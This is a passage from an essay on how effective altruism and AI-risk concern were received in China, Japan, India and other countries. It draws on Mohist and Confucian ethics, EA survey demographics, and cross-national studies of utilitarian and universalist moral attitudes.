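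Lao Mein underestimated how receptive the Chinese establishment would be to concern about AI extinction, since leading scientists signed the extinction statement within weeks of these posts. The advice to keep AI safety separate from effective altruism has held up better, as Yao and Zeng discuss extinction at official events without presenting themselves as members of any movement.

Reluctance to give to distant strangers is another difficulty. Lao Mein had lived comfortably on $12,000 a year and saw no reason to give hard-earned money to people who lived better than that. Catherine J. Wang, a young organiser, cites the writer Lin Yutang's view that Chinese individualism takes the family as its unit, so people look after their own and rarely think about charity. Arghya found that established donors, often from real estate, mostly support local causes, while younger donors with technology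 fortunes give more widely. These are impressions, as none of the three measured how Chinese people donate.

Todd's advice against rapid translation also had an effect. In 2023 a sarcastic commenter on *Question about contacting EAs in China* blamed him for delaying most such work by years. Some members preferred to keep the community small. The Tianxia Forum admits only Mandarin speakers or China specialists who have spent about twenty hours on global priorities and existential risk. Russell's and Ord's books still appeared in Chinese, and they are more about AI and extinction than charity.

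### Mozi, his Confucian critics and Buddhist ethics

Effective altruism may seem foreign to many Chinese readers, but one of its premises need not. The Chinese philosopher Mozi taught *jian ai*, or impartial care, which means caring for other families and states as one does for one's own. In *Mohism, Ruism, and Effective Altruism*, the American AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo compares Mozi with effective altruists at length, though he warns that he is no expert and does not read Chinese.

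He finds several close resemblances between Mozi's thought and effective altruism. Mozi listed the world's greatest harms and concluded that partiality caused them all. He held that killing ten people is ten times as bad as killing one. He admitted that court music was beautiful but condemned it because the money could have fed and clothed people. When a follower asked what he would discuss first in a foreign state, he said to choose whatever most needed attention there. Unlike most effective altruists, he wanted everyone to adopt the norms of a single superior, with rewards and punishments to make them impartial.

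When critics said that impartial care would harm one's parents, Mozi answered that a good son wants others to treat his parents well, and that the way to bring this about is to treat their parents well first. This argument does not extend to longtermism, because people born in a thousand years cannot return the favour. Mozi also wanted a larger population, but Kokotajlo cannot tell whether Mozi valued the extra people for their own sake or because they would strengthen the state.

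The Confucian philosopher Mengzi (Mencius) objected that to love everyone equally is to have no father. He thought compassion starts as a sprout within the family and grows outward, and that a doctrine that demands too much will kill it. He also doubted that an external standard could replace judgement, since a carpenter can give someone a compass but not skill. Fritz and Metz made similar objections from German and African starting points.

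A Confucian can still dread human extinction, because it would end every family line and the *Mengzi* calls having no descendants the worst way to fail one's parents. Like the communities that Abungu and colleagues described, a Confucian would not need to estimate how many descendants there might be to hold this view.

Zeng helped to draft the 2019 Beijing principles, which use the language of harmony and propose that countries cooperate on AI in a spirit of "optimizing symbiosis". Buddhist writers have mostly discussed how AI affects suffering and attention. Soraj Hongladarom, a philosopher in Bangkok, argues in *The Ethics of AI and Robotics* (2020) that a machine must be ethically as well as technically excellent, and he judges it by whether it relieves suffering. Like utilitarians, Buddhists care about the suffering of all sentient beings, but they seek release from suffering, which gives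 them little reason to think that creating trillions of lives would be good. These comparisons show which premises a reader could reach from Asian traditions, but not that Yao or Zhang reached their fears that way.

### Singapore, Japan and India

Singapore's government hosts scientific discussion through its AI safety institute, which brought researchers together on 18 and 19 May 2026 to update a shared list of research priorities. The list appears in Singapore AISI's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026). The steering committee includes Yao, Zhang, Xue and Tse, along with Bengio, Russell and Tegmark. Its Singaporean members come from two universities and the government's media and technology regulator. Effective altruists are therefore close to the process but do not run it, and the contributors speak only for themselves. As a small state that trades with both China and the United States, Singapore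 also has a diplomatic interest in hosting such meetings, whatever its officials think about the risk of extinction.

In Japan, the rationalist community did play an early part. Araya, a Tokyo company founded by the neuroscientist Ryota Kanai, held a conference on AI alignment in March 2023 with Conjecture, a London company that published much of its work on the rationalist forum LessWrong. Some Japanese researchers had their own approach. Hiroshi Yamakawa, who promotes AI modelled on the whole brain, shares Bostrom's fear for humanity's survival but looks to AI for protection. He argued in a 2019 paper that advanced technology lets a few destructive people endanger everyone, and that a stable AI system with shared values might keep the peace.

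Officials took up the subject through diplomacy. When Japan chaired the G7 group of rich democracies in 2023, the group's code of conduct for AI developers listed models that copy themselves among the risks to examine. Hiroaki Kitano of Sony, who has long campaigned to build an AI capable of Nobel-quality discoveries by 2050, contributed to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Taking part in that report does not imply that someone fears advanced AI or wants to slow it down.

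The same list includes Balaraman Ravindran, a machine-learning professor at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras. Singer and colleagues point out that India did not mention that advanced AI might be hard to control when it announced its safety institute in January 2025. In November 2025, the national guidelines from a committee Ravindran chaired listed loss of control alongside deepfakes, discrimination and threats to national security. International groups also brought the subject to Delhi, where Russell spoke in February 2026 at a session for policymakers that Digital Watch's *Policymaker's Guide to International AI Safety Coordination* (2026) summarises.

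There is very little direct testimony about how people in India have received the movement. One reader of Lao Mein's first post thought that "a similar thing is true in India" but did not elaborate. The evidence from Japan consists of conferences and official texts, which show who organised a discussion but not how many researchers it persuaded or why others stayed away.

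## What the distribution of effective altruists shows

In countries where little has been written about how people received effective altruism, a count of members can at least show whether the movement has taken hold. Rethink Priorities, a think tank with close ties to the movement, regularly surveys people who identify as effective altruists. In Elsey and Moss's *EA Survey 2024*, 34.4 per cent of respondents lived in the United States, 13.5 per cent in the United Kingdom, 32 per cent in the rest of Europe and 20 per cent in the rest of the world.

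Much of that last group lives in rich countries, since Canada and Australia alone account for 8.7 of its 20 percentage points. When a reader asked about low- and middle-income countries, the authors replied that these made up about 7 per cent of the sample, half of them in Brazil, India, China and the Philippines. With 2,078 respondents, that is no more than about 145 people from countries that hold over four-fifths of the world's population. In Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2019*, China and India together had 1.4 per cent of respondents, the same as Sweden, so someone living in Sweden was about 270 times as likely to be in the sample as someone living in China or India.

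In continental Europe, by contrast, Germany had 7.0 per cent of respondents in 2024 and the Netherlands 5.8 per cent. Relative to population, the Netherlands had about three times as many as the United States and Germany about four-fifths as many, despite the hostile newspaper coverage that German organisers complained of. In *Number of EAs per capita by country*, OscarD (2024) expected English-speaking countries to lead by a wide margin, but found similar rates in northern and western Europe, with Estonia far ahead of what its size would suggest. One reader of the post calculated that average income predicts most of the variation between countries. That fits several explanations, because richer countries also tend to have more universities, more English speakers and more people who can afford to give.

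### Changes since 2018

The figures for 2018 come from the *EA Survey 2018 Series* and those for 2020 from Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2020*.

| Year | People who answered | United States | United Kingdom | Everywhere else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 3,537 | 36% | 16% | 48% |
| 2020 | just over 2,000 | 39% | 14% | 47% |
| 2022 | over 3,500 | 35% | 14% | 51% |
| 2024 | 2,078 | 34% | 14% | 52% |

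The share of effective altruists living outside the two original centres has grown slowly and may have levelled off since 2022. The number of respondents from outside those centres fell from roughly 1,800 to 1,100 over the same two years because about 40 per cent fewer people took part in the survey.

That fall is weak evidence that the movement shrank, because participation had also dropped from 2,904 people in 2015 to 1,837 in 2017 and then recovered. One reader suspected that scandals had driven left-wing members out, so Moss looked for the 2022 respondents in the 2024 data. The share he could not find was similar across groups, at 77 per cent of those on the left, 73 per cent of those on the centre left and 74 per cent of those in the centre. Some had presumably left the movement, while others had skipped the survey or used a different email address.

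There is better evidence that the movement spread beyond Britain and America before 2020. Of the respondents who joined in its earliest years, 85 to 91 per cent lived in one of those two countries, while at least half of those who joined in 2017 or later lived elsewhere. Rethink Priorities found much the same pattern in its earlier surveys, which makes it less likely that the difference arose only because Britons and Americans stayed in the movement longer.

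### Who answers the survey

*Please Take the EA Survey 2024* (Sleegers and Moss, 2024) invited anyone who broadly identified with effective altruism or was engaged with the community "however loosely". The invitations go out mainly through the movement's own channels. In 2020, 23 per cent of respondents arrived through 80,000 Hours, 20 per cent through the EA Forum and 15 per cent through local groups, according to Rethink Priorities' *Demographics*.

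The survey's geographic results depend on how people reached it. Only 22 per cent of the people who came through local groups lived in the United States, compared with 65 per cent of those who came through LessWrong or the Reddit forum of the blog Slate Star Codex. If twice as many people had answered through local groups that year and nothing else had changed, the American share would have been about 37 per cent instead of 39, a difference as large as the whole decline between 2018 and 2024. A keen organiser can also get nearly every member in a small country to answer, which may explain part of Estonia's lead.

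Nobody has a full list of effective altruists, so the analysts cannot correct for these effects the way pollsters correct a sample of voters. They know that engaged members are more likely to answer than people who have read an article or two.

A more serious limitation for this subject is that people who read about longtermism and disliked it have no reason to fill in the survey. People who fear AI but want nothing to do with effective altruism probably won't either, so the survey would miss people like the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao. A low count in a country could mean that people there rejected the ideas, never heard of them, or accepted the warning about AI without becoming effective altruists.

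### Emigration

Some members from poorer countries are counted in the figures for richer ones because they have moved there. In 2022, 1.8 per cent of respondents gave India as their country of origin, but fewer than half that number lived there, and the largest group of emigrants had gone to the United States. In 2024, 34 per cent of respondents living in the United Kingdom came from another country, as did 12 per cent of those in the United States. People who came from the United Kingdom and lived there therefore made up only about 9 per cent of the whole sample.

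Emigration more than halves India's figure, so a count by residence understates interest among Indians. But emigration explains little of the overall gap. India has more than a sixth of the world's population, and it would have had less than a fiftieth of the respondents even if every Indian emigrant had stayed at home. The survey's figures on origin also don't show where people first heard of the ideas. An Indian engineer who learned about effective altruism at a university in California is evidence of its reception in California as much as in India.

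### Priorities by country

Effective altruists' priorities differ little between countries with large samples. Elsey and Moss took each respondent's average rating for AI risk, biosecurity, nuclear security and existential risk and subtracted their average rating for global health and mental health. Among countries with at least 100 respondents, this score was 0.18 points higher in the United Kingdom than in the United States, while individuals within each country typically differed by about a point.

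Such differences can also reverse quickly. In 2018, British members gave AI risk less support and global poverty more support than members in the other main countries did. By 2024 they rated AI relatively higher than Americans did. A lasting difference in moral culture would not reverse in six years, so recruitment or the influence of particular organisations seems a better explanation.

Comparisons with poorer countries are much less reliable. In 2020, respondents outside Europe and the United States rated global poverty and climate change higher, and AI risk lower, than respondents in those places did. In *EA Survey 2024 Cause Prioritization*, Pedersen and Moss at first found that living outside the United States affected ratings of AI, climate change and mental health. When they examined countries separately, they found that Americans answered much like respondents in most other countries.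 A few countries with unusual answers, such as the Philippines and India, had probably produced the first result, so Pedersen and Moss dropped country from the analysis. Brazil, India, China and the Philippines averaged fewer than twenty respondents each, too few to establish what effective altruists in any of them think.

Engagement predicted respondents' priorities better than anything else. Highly engaged respondents wanted 39 per cent of the movement's resources to go to longtermist causes, while less engaged respondents wanted 30 per cent to go to those causes and 46 per cent to people alive now. In 2024, 41 per cent of British respondents were highly engaged, compared with 25 per cent of those outside Europe and the United States. A lower rating for AI in Brazil might therefore reflect a shorter or looser connection with the movement. Doubts that AI deserves priority could also lead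 people to become less involved.

Effective altruists also disagree about longtermism. Pedersen and Moss asked whether effects on the very long-term future are the most important consideration in doing good, and the answers clustered for and against. Yet about 70 per cent of respondents called AI risk a top or near-top priority. Those who agreed with the longtermist statement rated AI risk higher on average, but a country with many effective altruists may still have many who reject longtermism.

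### Lack of contact

Many people who would like effective altruism's ideas may never have encountered them. For *Most students who would agree with EA ideas haven't heard of EA*, Caviola, Morrisey and Lewis (2022) surveyed a roughly representative sample of 938 New York University students online. About 41 per cent said they had heard of effective altruism, but only 7.4 per cent could explain it. After reading a one-page introduction, 235 students, a quarter of the sample, agreed with it fairly strongly. Only 25 of them had been able to explain effective altruism beforehand.

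Caviola and colleagues also identified a smaller group, 8.8 per cent of the sample, who agreed with the text, wanted to learn more and scored highly on two psychological measures of altruism. Most of them had not known of effective altruism either. If the sample was representative, the university had about 3,800 students who would be very sympathetic to the movement but had never come across it.

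Few of the students did anything further, however. About 63 per cent said they could imagine giving a tenth of their income to the most effective charities, but during the survey period only two people with the university's email addresses signed up for the movement's newsletter. The authors suggest that students who had not yet found the movement may be less curious or less ready to act than those who had. Even in New York, most students who knew of effective altruism had not joined in. Only about 175 had taken part in the university's effective-altruist group, roughly one for every twenty who could explain the idea.

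The students also read a short text on existential risk that quoted Ord's estimate of one in six. Afterwards, half of them put the chance of human extinction this century at 10 per cent or more, probably in part because they had just read his figure. Nearly half of that group still did not consider reducing the risk a global priority. Some of them may have thought that nothing could be done.

People who disagreed with the introduction often wrote that personal connections should be part of doing good, or that the view was very Western. Confucian and African critics make similar objections, so these objections alone cannot explain why the movement is smaller in Asia and Africa than in America.

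Few students knew of effective altruism even at an American university with its own group, so lack of awareness is a likely reason for low numbers where there is no group, though students in Nairobi or Jakarta might not answer as New Yorkers did. *Reflections on bottlenecks facing potential African EAs*, by a Nigerian organiser, describes interest among students and young professionals when they first hear of the movement. An organiser mostly meets people who were curious enough to come, so this shows that some Nigerians like the ideas, but not how many.

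### Cost, and the choice to concentrate

*An Elephant in the Community Building Room*, by a South African organiser who moved to the United States in 2016, describes two ways to build the movement. "Global EA" would spread the ideas as widely as possible, because anyone can do more good by choosing well, and would fund groups far from the centres of power and at less prestigious universities. "Narrow EA" would seek out the few people with the most power or potential and persuade them to use it for others, concentrating on places like Oxford and Harvard.

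The organiser once believed in the global approach but had come to think the narrow one probably does more good. Flying people from South Africa or India to a conference in Britain or America often costs about four times as much as bringing local participants, and many need visas. The movement had also shifted towards AI and biosecurity, where people from poorer countries had fewer chances to contribute cheaply. The organiser suspected funders had already chosen the narrow approach without saying so, and felt guilty about the money spent on moving to Boston for work a local graduate could have done.

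Several readers defended the global approach. One argued that culture strongly influences which causes people choose, so a movement drawn from many cultures is more likely to find the right causes and less likely to serve the interests of a rich elite. This reader would still have given priority to Oxford and Harvard but would have put Delhi and Nairobi ahead of less influential British universities, partly because people in those cities know the local problems. Another reader argued that building a community in Nigeria now would be worthwhile because the country might be a global power in fifty years. Some groups in poorer countries have since done their own research on what to work on.

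Others questioned the cost calculation behind the organiser's guilt. They argued that moving to another country is a one-time expense that a whole career can repay. If the price of a flight is enough to make recruiting someone not worthwhile, then on their view recruiting must be worth very little, which is a reason to doubt the narrow approach too.

The strongest case for the narrow approach depends on dangerous AI arriving soon. If it is only a few years away, a movement that believes in the danger will look for people who can already influence the leading laboratories and governments, and Nigeria's prospects in fifty years will matter much less to its plans. Concern about AI could therefore keep the movement small in poorer countries even if people there did not object to it.

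There is some evidence that concentrating outreach affected who joined. In 2024, nearly 30 per cent of respondents who named a university had attended one of the world's 25 highest-ranked, and almost 80 per cent had attended one of the top 200. The analysts attribute this partly to heavier outreach at such universities. But the organiser acknowledged having little empirical evidence that concentration is more effective, and knew of no document in which a funder had adopted it as policy.

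Rethink Priorities suggested that members far from the movement's centres report lower engagement partly because they have fewer chances to attend conferences, lead groups or work for its organisations. Less engaged people are less likely to answer the survey, so it probably also undercounts sympathisers in poorer countries.

### Dislike of the ideas

People in some countries may still like the ideas less. Members in continental Europe rated their satisfaction with the community at 7.4 out of 10 in 2024, slightly above the 7.0 in Britain and 6.9 in America, but people who disliked it had mostly left or never joined. To detect rejection, researchers would have to question people regardless of any connection to the movement, as Caviola and colleagues did.

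If random samples of students in New York and Lagos read the same introduction and were about equally likely to sign up for a course afterwards, that would suggest the movement is small in Nigeria because of limited contact, cost or strategy. Psychologists have already compared moral attitudes across many countries using samples that were not limited to people who knew of the movement.

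## Whether utilitarian attitudes differ across cultures

Effective altruism might attract few members in countries where people were much less utilitarian than elsewhere, even if everybody there had heard of it. Psychologists and economists have looked for differences by asking people in dozens of countries whether they would kill one person to save several, how they would divide money between a friend and a stranger, and which leaders they would trust. National averages differ, but people within the same country differ from one another much more.

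### Two parts of utilitarian thinking

The best-known test of utilitarian attitudes is the trolley problem, which the British philosopher Philippa Foot introduced in 1967. A runaway trolley is about to kill five people on a track. In a version called Switch, a bystander can divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one person. In Footbridge, he can stop it only by pushing a large man off a bridge into its path. In Loop, the side track curves back towards the five, so diverting the trolley saves them only because it hits the one person and stops.

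A strict utilitarian gives the same answer in every case, because one death is better than five. Most people find it harder to approve of pushing the man, which requires physical force and uses his death as the means of saving the others. In Switch, the death is a side effect.

These dilemmas are a poor guide to generosity, because someone may approve of pushing the man either out of concern for the five or because killing troubles her less than it troubles other people. In 2015 the philosopher Guy Kahane and colleagues argued that utilitarian answers to such dilemmas do not reflect impartial concern for the greater good. Paul Conway and colleagues replied in 2018 that they do.

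Kahane's group also built the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale, which measures the two attitudes separately by asking respondents to rate their agreement with nine statements on a seven-point scale. All nine appear in the supplement to *Situational factors shape moral judgements in the trolley dilemma*, a 2022 study by Bence Bago and a large international team. Five statements measure impartial beneficence, the utilitarian demand for equal concern for strangers. For example, they say that people should care equally about all human beings, and that we should feel obliged to give a spare kidney to someone whose kidneys have failed. The other four measure instrumental harm, the part of utilitarian thinking that permits harming some people to help a larger number. They include statements endorsing the torture of an innocent person to find a bomb and a short period of political oppression to secure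 the general happiness. People who have lived under a dictatorship may doubt that the period would be short, so a low score need not reflect a different moral theory.

The first premise of the longtermist case, that everyone's well-being counts equally, is a form of impartial beneficence. Greaves and MacAskill's claim that ordinary moral limits matter little when the stakes are high enough comes close to accepting instrumental harm. A person can care equally about everyone and still refuse to torture anybody, so a single utilitarianism score could hide the most important disagreement.

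### Killing one person to save five

Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020), in *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries*, analysed 70,000 people's answers to the three classic trolley dilemmas. The participants were visitors to the Moral Machine, a website about the ethics of self-driving cars that also offered these dilemmas in ten languages. The analysis includes every country from which at least 200 visitors answered all three between June 2017 and March 2019.

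On average across the 42 countries, 81 per cent of visitors accepted the sacrifice in Switch, 72 per cent in Loop and 51 per cent in Footbridge, and the order was the same in every country. The difference between Switch and Loop was small and fairly uniform across countries, while the difference between Loop and Footbridge was about twice as large and varied much more. Culture therefore seems to have a particularly strong influence on what people think about pushing the man in Footbridge.

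Countries also differed in how readily people accepted any sacrifice. Awad and colleagues connect this with relational mobility, or how easily people in a society can find new friends and leave old ones. Earlier experiments had shown that people who approve of sacrificing one person to save several seem less trustworthy to others. Seeming untrustworthy does more harm where friendships last for life and are hard to replace, so people there may avoid expressing this opinion or even holding it. The opposite was also possible, since people who can easily change friends have to compete harder to be chosen.

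The data fit the first idea better. In the 23 countries with figures for both, the correlation between relational mobility and acceptance of the sacrifice was 0.67 for Switch, 0.56 for Loop and 0.64 for Footbridge. Relational mobility therefore accounts statistically for 31 to 45 per cent of the variation between countries. The association persisted after Awad and colleagues allowed for individualism, national income and religiosity. However, it came mostly from a few Asian countries, and a correlation across so few countries cannot establish that relational mobility causes the moral views.

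Chinese and Japanese visitors accepted sacrifice much less often than Americans did. This agrees with an earlier survey of random samples of 1,000 people in China, Russia and the United States. But Americans are among the most accepting in the West, while the Chinese and Japanese are among the least accepting in Asia, so comparing only these countries exaggerates the difference between East and West. Acceptance also varies widely within Asia, from Vietnam at the high end to China at the low end.

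The visitors were not typical of their countries. Of the roughly 20,000 who answered questions about themselves, 75 per cent were men, 75 per cent were under 32 and 73 per cent had a college education. Young people seem more willing than their elders to accept the sacrifice in Footbridge, so acceptance among the general public would probably be lower. The skew matters less here than it usually would, since effective altruists are also mostly male and university-educated. A more serious gap is that none of the 42 countries is in Africa.

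In *Situational factors shape moral judgements in the trolley dilemma* (2022), Bago's team repeated American experiments in 45 countries on every inhabited continent. In the original experiments, published in 2009, Joshua Greene and colleagues varied the details of the story to find out what people object to. In one version, a bystander called Joe pushes a workman off the footbridge with a pole. In another, he presses a switch that opens a trap door under the workman's feet. Joe intends the workman's death in both versions, and only the physical force differs.

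Bago's team found that physical force made sacrificing one person to save others less acceptable in all three of the study's cultural clusters, Western, Eastern and Southern. Greene's group had also found that force matters more when the death is a means of saving the others than when it is a side effect. Bago's team confirmed this in the Western cluster, but their evidence from the Eastern and Southern clusters was inconclusive and depended on which participants they excluded. They found no strong association between moral judgements and individualism or collectivism, so the contrast between individualist Westerners and collectivist Asians does little to explain these judgements.

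A strict utilitarian would not care whether someone pushed a man off a footbridge with a pole or dropped him through a trap door to save others, but people in every region do. Utilitarian reasoning therefore does not explain why people in the countries that produced effective altruism differ from people elsewhere in how often they accept such a sacrifice.

### Generosity to strangers

The best evidence on impartiality comes from the Global Universalism Survey, which Cappelen, Enke and Tungodden designed and report in *Universalism* (2025). The polling company Gallup surveyed 63,788 people in nationally representative samples from 60 countries between September 2020 and February 2021. The countries contain about 85 per cent of the world's population, and 11 of them are in sub-Saharan Africa.

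Respondents imagined dividing $1,000, or a comparable local sum, between two other people with the same standard of living. In some questions, one was a stranger from the respondent's country and the other was someone closer, such as a relative, a friend or a person of the same religion. In another, one was a compatriot and the other came from anywhere in the world. Survey researchers use the term moral universalism for treating strangers as generously as members of one's own group, so a complete universalist would always split the money equally.

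About 27 per cent of respondents did so, while 6 per cent gave everything to the closer person every time. The average share given to the more distant person ranged from about 26 per cent in China, India and Israel to 46 per cent in Ethiopia. But country of residence explained only 8.4 per cent of the variation between individuals. Some of the rest is measurement error from careless answers or interviewers' mistakes, but much of it probably reflects real disagreement between people in the same country.

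People in rich Western countries were not unusually impartial. Nigeria, Zambia and Brazil all ranked above Britain and the United States, and Germany, which has one of the larger effective-altruist communities, was in the bottom third. African countries did not share a single attitude, since Kenya ranked close to Norway and the Netherlands while neighbouring Uganda was fifth from the bottom. A country's average income was almost unrelated to its people's generosity to foreigners, but people in richer countries were less generous to strangers at home.

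Cappelen and colleagues also looked for historical explanations. Universalism was stronger in democracies, and weaker in countries with tight kinship networks and in those where farmers had relied heavily on irrigation, which requires close cooperation between neighbours. Among immigrants living in the same country, they found that people from more democratic homelands were more universalist, which is some evidence that democracy itself has an effect.

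Researchers tested whether people who favour their friends and relatives think they ought to be impartial. They asked a random half of the respondents how much it would be morally right to give, and the others how much they would give. The closer person's share was about 63 per cent in both groups, and only 0.6 percentage points lower with the moral wording. Most people who favoured their own group apparently thought they were right to do so. Organisers who assume that everyone believes in impartiality but fails to live up to it will therefore misunderstand many of their listeners, in Britain as well as in China.

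University graduates were more universalist than non-graduates in rich Western countries, but less universalist in low- and middle-income countries. Effective altruists recruit mostly through universities, so in poorer countries the people they reach may be slightly less receptive to impartiality than their compatriots. The differences are at most a few percentage points, and poorer countries may still have many impartial graduates.

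The money was hypothetical, but people who shared more with strangers were more likely to report having helped one in the past month. The questions are an imperfect test of effective altruism because respondents had to assume that both recipients were equally well off. Effective altruists usually ask people to help strangers abroad because those strangers are much poorer and the money does more good there. Someone who favours her neighbour over an equally well-off stranger might still send the money abroad if it would save a life.

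### Trust in utilitarian leaders

People who are not utilitarians might still trust someone who is. For *Moral dilemmas and trust in leaders during a global health crisis* (2021), Everett, Colombatto and colleagues recruited 23,929 people in 22 countries on six continents in late 2020, with samples broadly representative by age and gender. Participants read about leaders who took either a utilitarian or a non-utilitarian position in debates about the Covid-19 pandemic, three about instrumental harm and two about impartial beneficence.

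Participants rated their trust in a leader on a seven-point scale. In a separate task, they voted for one of two leaders to take charge of a group's donation to UNICEF, knowing that the winner could keep some of the money. The table gives the share of votes for the leader who took the utilitarian position.

| Debate | Position of the utilitarian leader | Share of votes |
|---|---|---|
| Lockdown | Consider reopening, because long restrictions also reduce well-being | 39.5% |
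| Contact tracing | Make tracing devices compulsory | 29.4% |
| Ventilators | Give priority to younger and healthier patients | 14.9% |
| Protective equipment | Send it wherever it does the most good, including abroad | 58.8% |
| Medicine | Send it wherever it does the most good, including abroad | 61.1% |

Overall, 28 per cent voted for the utilitarian leader in the debates about instrumental harm and 60 per cent in those about impartial beneficence. Leaders who endorsed instrumental harm scored 3.35 for trust, against 4.95 for those who rejected it. Leaders who endorsed impartial beneficence scored 4.51, against 3.98 for those who put their own country first. Endorsing instrumental harm lowered trust by about three times as much as endorsing impartial beneficence raised it.

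In all 22 countries, including Brazil, India, China and South Africa, the two kinds of utilitarian position affected trust differently. On the trust ratings, the difference was smallest in Israel, South Korea and China, and largest in Brazil, the United Arab Emirates and Norway. Everett and colleagues speculate that people in societies with strong family ties may trust utilitarians less when utilitarian solutions conflict with local obligations, but they did not test this.

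The finding that people support impartial leaders is less secure than the finding that they distrust harmful ones. After Everett and colleagues controlled for participants' own policy preferences and personal characteristics, votes in the debates about impartial beneficence split evenly. Nearly half of the participants also failed a comprehension check on the voting task, though including them in the analysis made little difference.

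Participants judged unnamed politicians during a pandemic, so the results may not apply to philosophers who warn about AI, but they suggest which proposals are likely to make people trust those philosophers less. Bostrom's suggestion that states might need every citizen to wear a surveillance tag resembles the compulsory tracing devices, which fewer than a third of voters supported. An appeal to protect people in every country is closer to the position on medicine, which most voters supported. But the foreigners who would have received the medicine were already alive, so the experiment doesn't show how people would respond to a leader who put future generations first.

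### The moral outlook of effective altruists

Effective altruists score high on both parts of the Oxford scale. In *Mapping the moral architecture of effective and extraordinary altruism*, Law, Syropoulos and colleagues (2025) gave the scale and several other questionnaires to 119 effective altruists, 65 people who had donated an organ to a stranger, and 176 demographically similar ordinary adults. Effective altruists agreed most strongly with impartial beneficence, followed by the organ donors and then the ordinary adults.

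The groups differed more sharply on instrumental harm. Effective altruists scored 0.96 standard deviations above the ordinary adults and 1.18 above the organ donors. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average effective altruist was more willing to accept instrumental harm than about 83 per cent of ordinary adults.

Effective altruists endorse harming some people for the greater good more strongly than most people do. Law and colleagues find this striking because the movement's founding texts reject such harm. They warn that some members may agree with statements endorsing it to show that they think like utilitarians, with no intention of acting on them. Still, this attitude lowered trust in leaders in 22 countries, and outsiders who suspect that effective altruists would accept such harm have some grounds for the suspicion.

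Effective altruists also expressed less concern for friends and family than either of the other groups, and gave less weight to reciprocity, authority and loyalty to relatives. Mengzi's and Metz's complaint that impartiality slights the family therefore matches attitudes in the movement, though a low score on a questionnaire is not evidence that anyone neglects their parents.

The organ donors cared more about strangers than ordinary adults did, but they did not accept instrumental harm or care less about their friends and families. They also valued group loyalty more. Across all three samples, people who valued group loyalty tended to support impartial help more, while those who valued family loyalty tended to support it less. If the same were true in other cultures, communal values such as those of ubuntu would not necessarily hinder concern for distant people.

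That remains a guess, since most participants came from rich Western countries. The sample also had too few effective altruists to compare them across regions. Agreement with a principle did not always lead to action. In one task, participants chose repeatedly between a more and a less effective charity, and one of their choices determined a real $1 donation. Effective altruists who agreed more strongly with impartial beneficence did not choose the effective charity more often, but those who extended moral concern to a wider range of people and animals did.

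Among these studies, *Altruistic, More than Reputational Concerns, Drive Legacy Motives, Values, and Aspirations*, by Bae, Syropoulos and colleagues, comes closest to measuring concern for people in the future. It uses data from more than 900,000 participants in over 100 countries to compare altruistic motives with selfish ones, including the desire to leave something that benefits later generations and the desire to be remembered by them. Altruistic motives were stronger across rich and poor societies, with some variation between nations, and the difference was especially large among effective altruists and organ donors.

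People may have given answers that made them look good. Bae and colleagues reply that ordinary respondents would then have claimed to be as altruistic as the organ donors, but they did not. The reply is only partly convincing, because known altruists may care more than other people about appearing altruistic.

Wanting to leave a good legacy is also a much weaker commitment than longtermism. The study contrasts helping later generations with being remembered by them, not with helping people alive now, which is the choice that strong longtermism is about. A grandmother in Lagos may want to leave her grandchildren a better world without having an opinion about how much the year 12000 should matter.

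### From moral attitudes to arguments about AI

None of these studies tested a longtermist argument about AI, and people's views on trolley problems and helping strangers can only loosely predict how they would react to one. In the trolley problem, five people will certainly die unless someone acts. Greaves and MacAskill argue for spending a billion dollars to reduce a catastrophe's probability by one in 100,000. Someone who would push a man off a bridge to prevent five certain deaths might still consider that a bad use of the money. None of the nine statements in the Oxford scale mentions people who do not yet exist or involves a small probability.

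The scale also does not measure fear of AI. Andrew Yao could disagree with all nine statements and still expect advanced AI to eliminate us. The studies are therefore relevant to the philosophy behind arguments about AI risk, but not to the claim that AI is dangerous.

The participants were members of the public, website visitors and students, so few of them are likely to have been AI researchers. In the survey of universalism, graduates were more impartial than their compatriots in some countries and less impartial in others, so a national average is a poor guide to the views of a country's scientists. A survey of computer scientists in Beijing, Nairobi and São Paulo might find attitudes quite unlike those of the general population, and might also find that the three groups resemble one another.

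Similar attitudes can also lead to different political opinions in different places. Respondents to the universalism survey also said whether their government should concentrate on helping the poor at home or abroad, on the national or the global environment, and on having a strong military. In rich Western countries, people who were generous to strangers tended to favour more international policies. The link was half as strong in rich countries elsewhere, such as Japan and South Korea, and in poorer countries universalism had very little connection with political views. A Kenyan who divides money equally between a neighbour and a foreigner may therefore still want her government to spend at home.

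Researchers could deal with most of these difficulties by surveying AI specialists in several countries with the Oxford scale and a separate question about each premise of the longtermist case. If scientists who rejected impartial beneficence were as worried about AI as those who accepted it, that would be good evidence that worry about AI does not depend on the philosophy.

### How much a difference in averages can explain

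A small difference between national averages can produce a large difference in the number of people with unusual views. As an invented example, suppose that people join effective altruism only if they score at least 2.5 standard deviations above Country A's average on some measure of utilitarian attitudes, and that scores in each country follow a bell curve of the same width. If Country B's average were 0.3 standard deviations higher, the two countries' scores would mostly overlap, but Country A would have about 6,200 potential members per million people and Country B about 13,900.

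Differences of this size cannot explain gaps of tenfold or more. In the example, the two averages would have to be almost one standard deviation apart to produce a tenfold gap. They would have to be about 1.6 standard deviations apart to produce a gap as large as the one between Sweden and the combined population of China and India in the 2019 survey of effective altruists.

In the universalism survey, country explained 8.4 per cent of the variation, so a typical country's average was about 0.3 standard deviations from the overall average, using the standard deviation among people in the same country. The invented figure is therefore realistic for most pairs of countries.

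China and India averaged about 12 percentage points, or roughly 0.85 standard deviations, below the average country. With the same distant cut-off, each would have only about a fifteenth as many potential members per person as the average country. Lower impartiality could therefore partly explain why effective altruism has so few members there, but it would not explain the whole gap.

A sharp cut-off also exaggerates the effect, because not all effective altruists are extreme scorers. On instrumental harm, Law and colleagues measured the gap between effective altruists and ordinary adults precisely, at 0.96 standard deviations, which means that about one ordinary adult in six scores as high as the average effective altruist. If the chance of joining instead rose gradually with a person's score, just steeply enough to produce that gap, a country whose average was 0.3 standard deviations higher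 would have only a third more members. A country whose average was 0.85 standard deviations lower would have a little under half as many.

Measurement error obscures real differences between people, so the true effects may be somewhat larger than these. But even a much larger effect would not explain why effective altruism has far fewer members in Nigeria than in Britain, because people in Nigeria shared more with strangers than the British did.

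## What effective-altruist groups in poorer countries choose to work on

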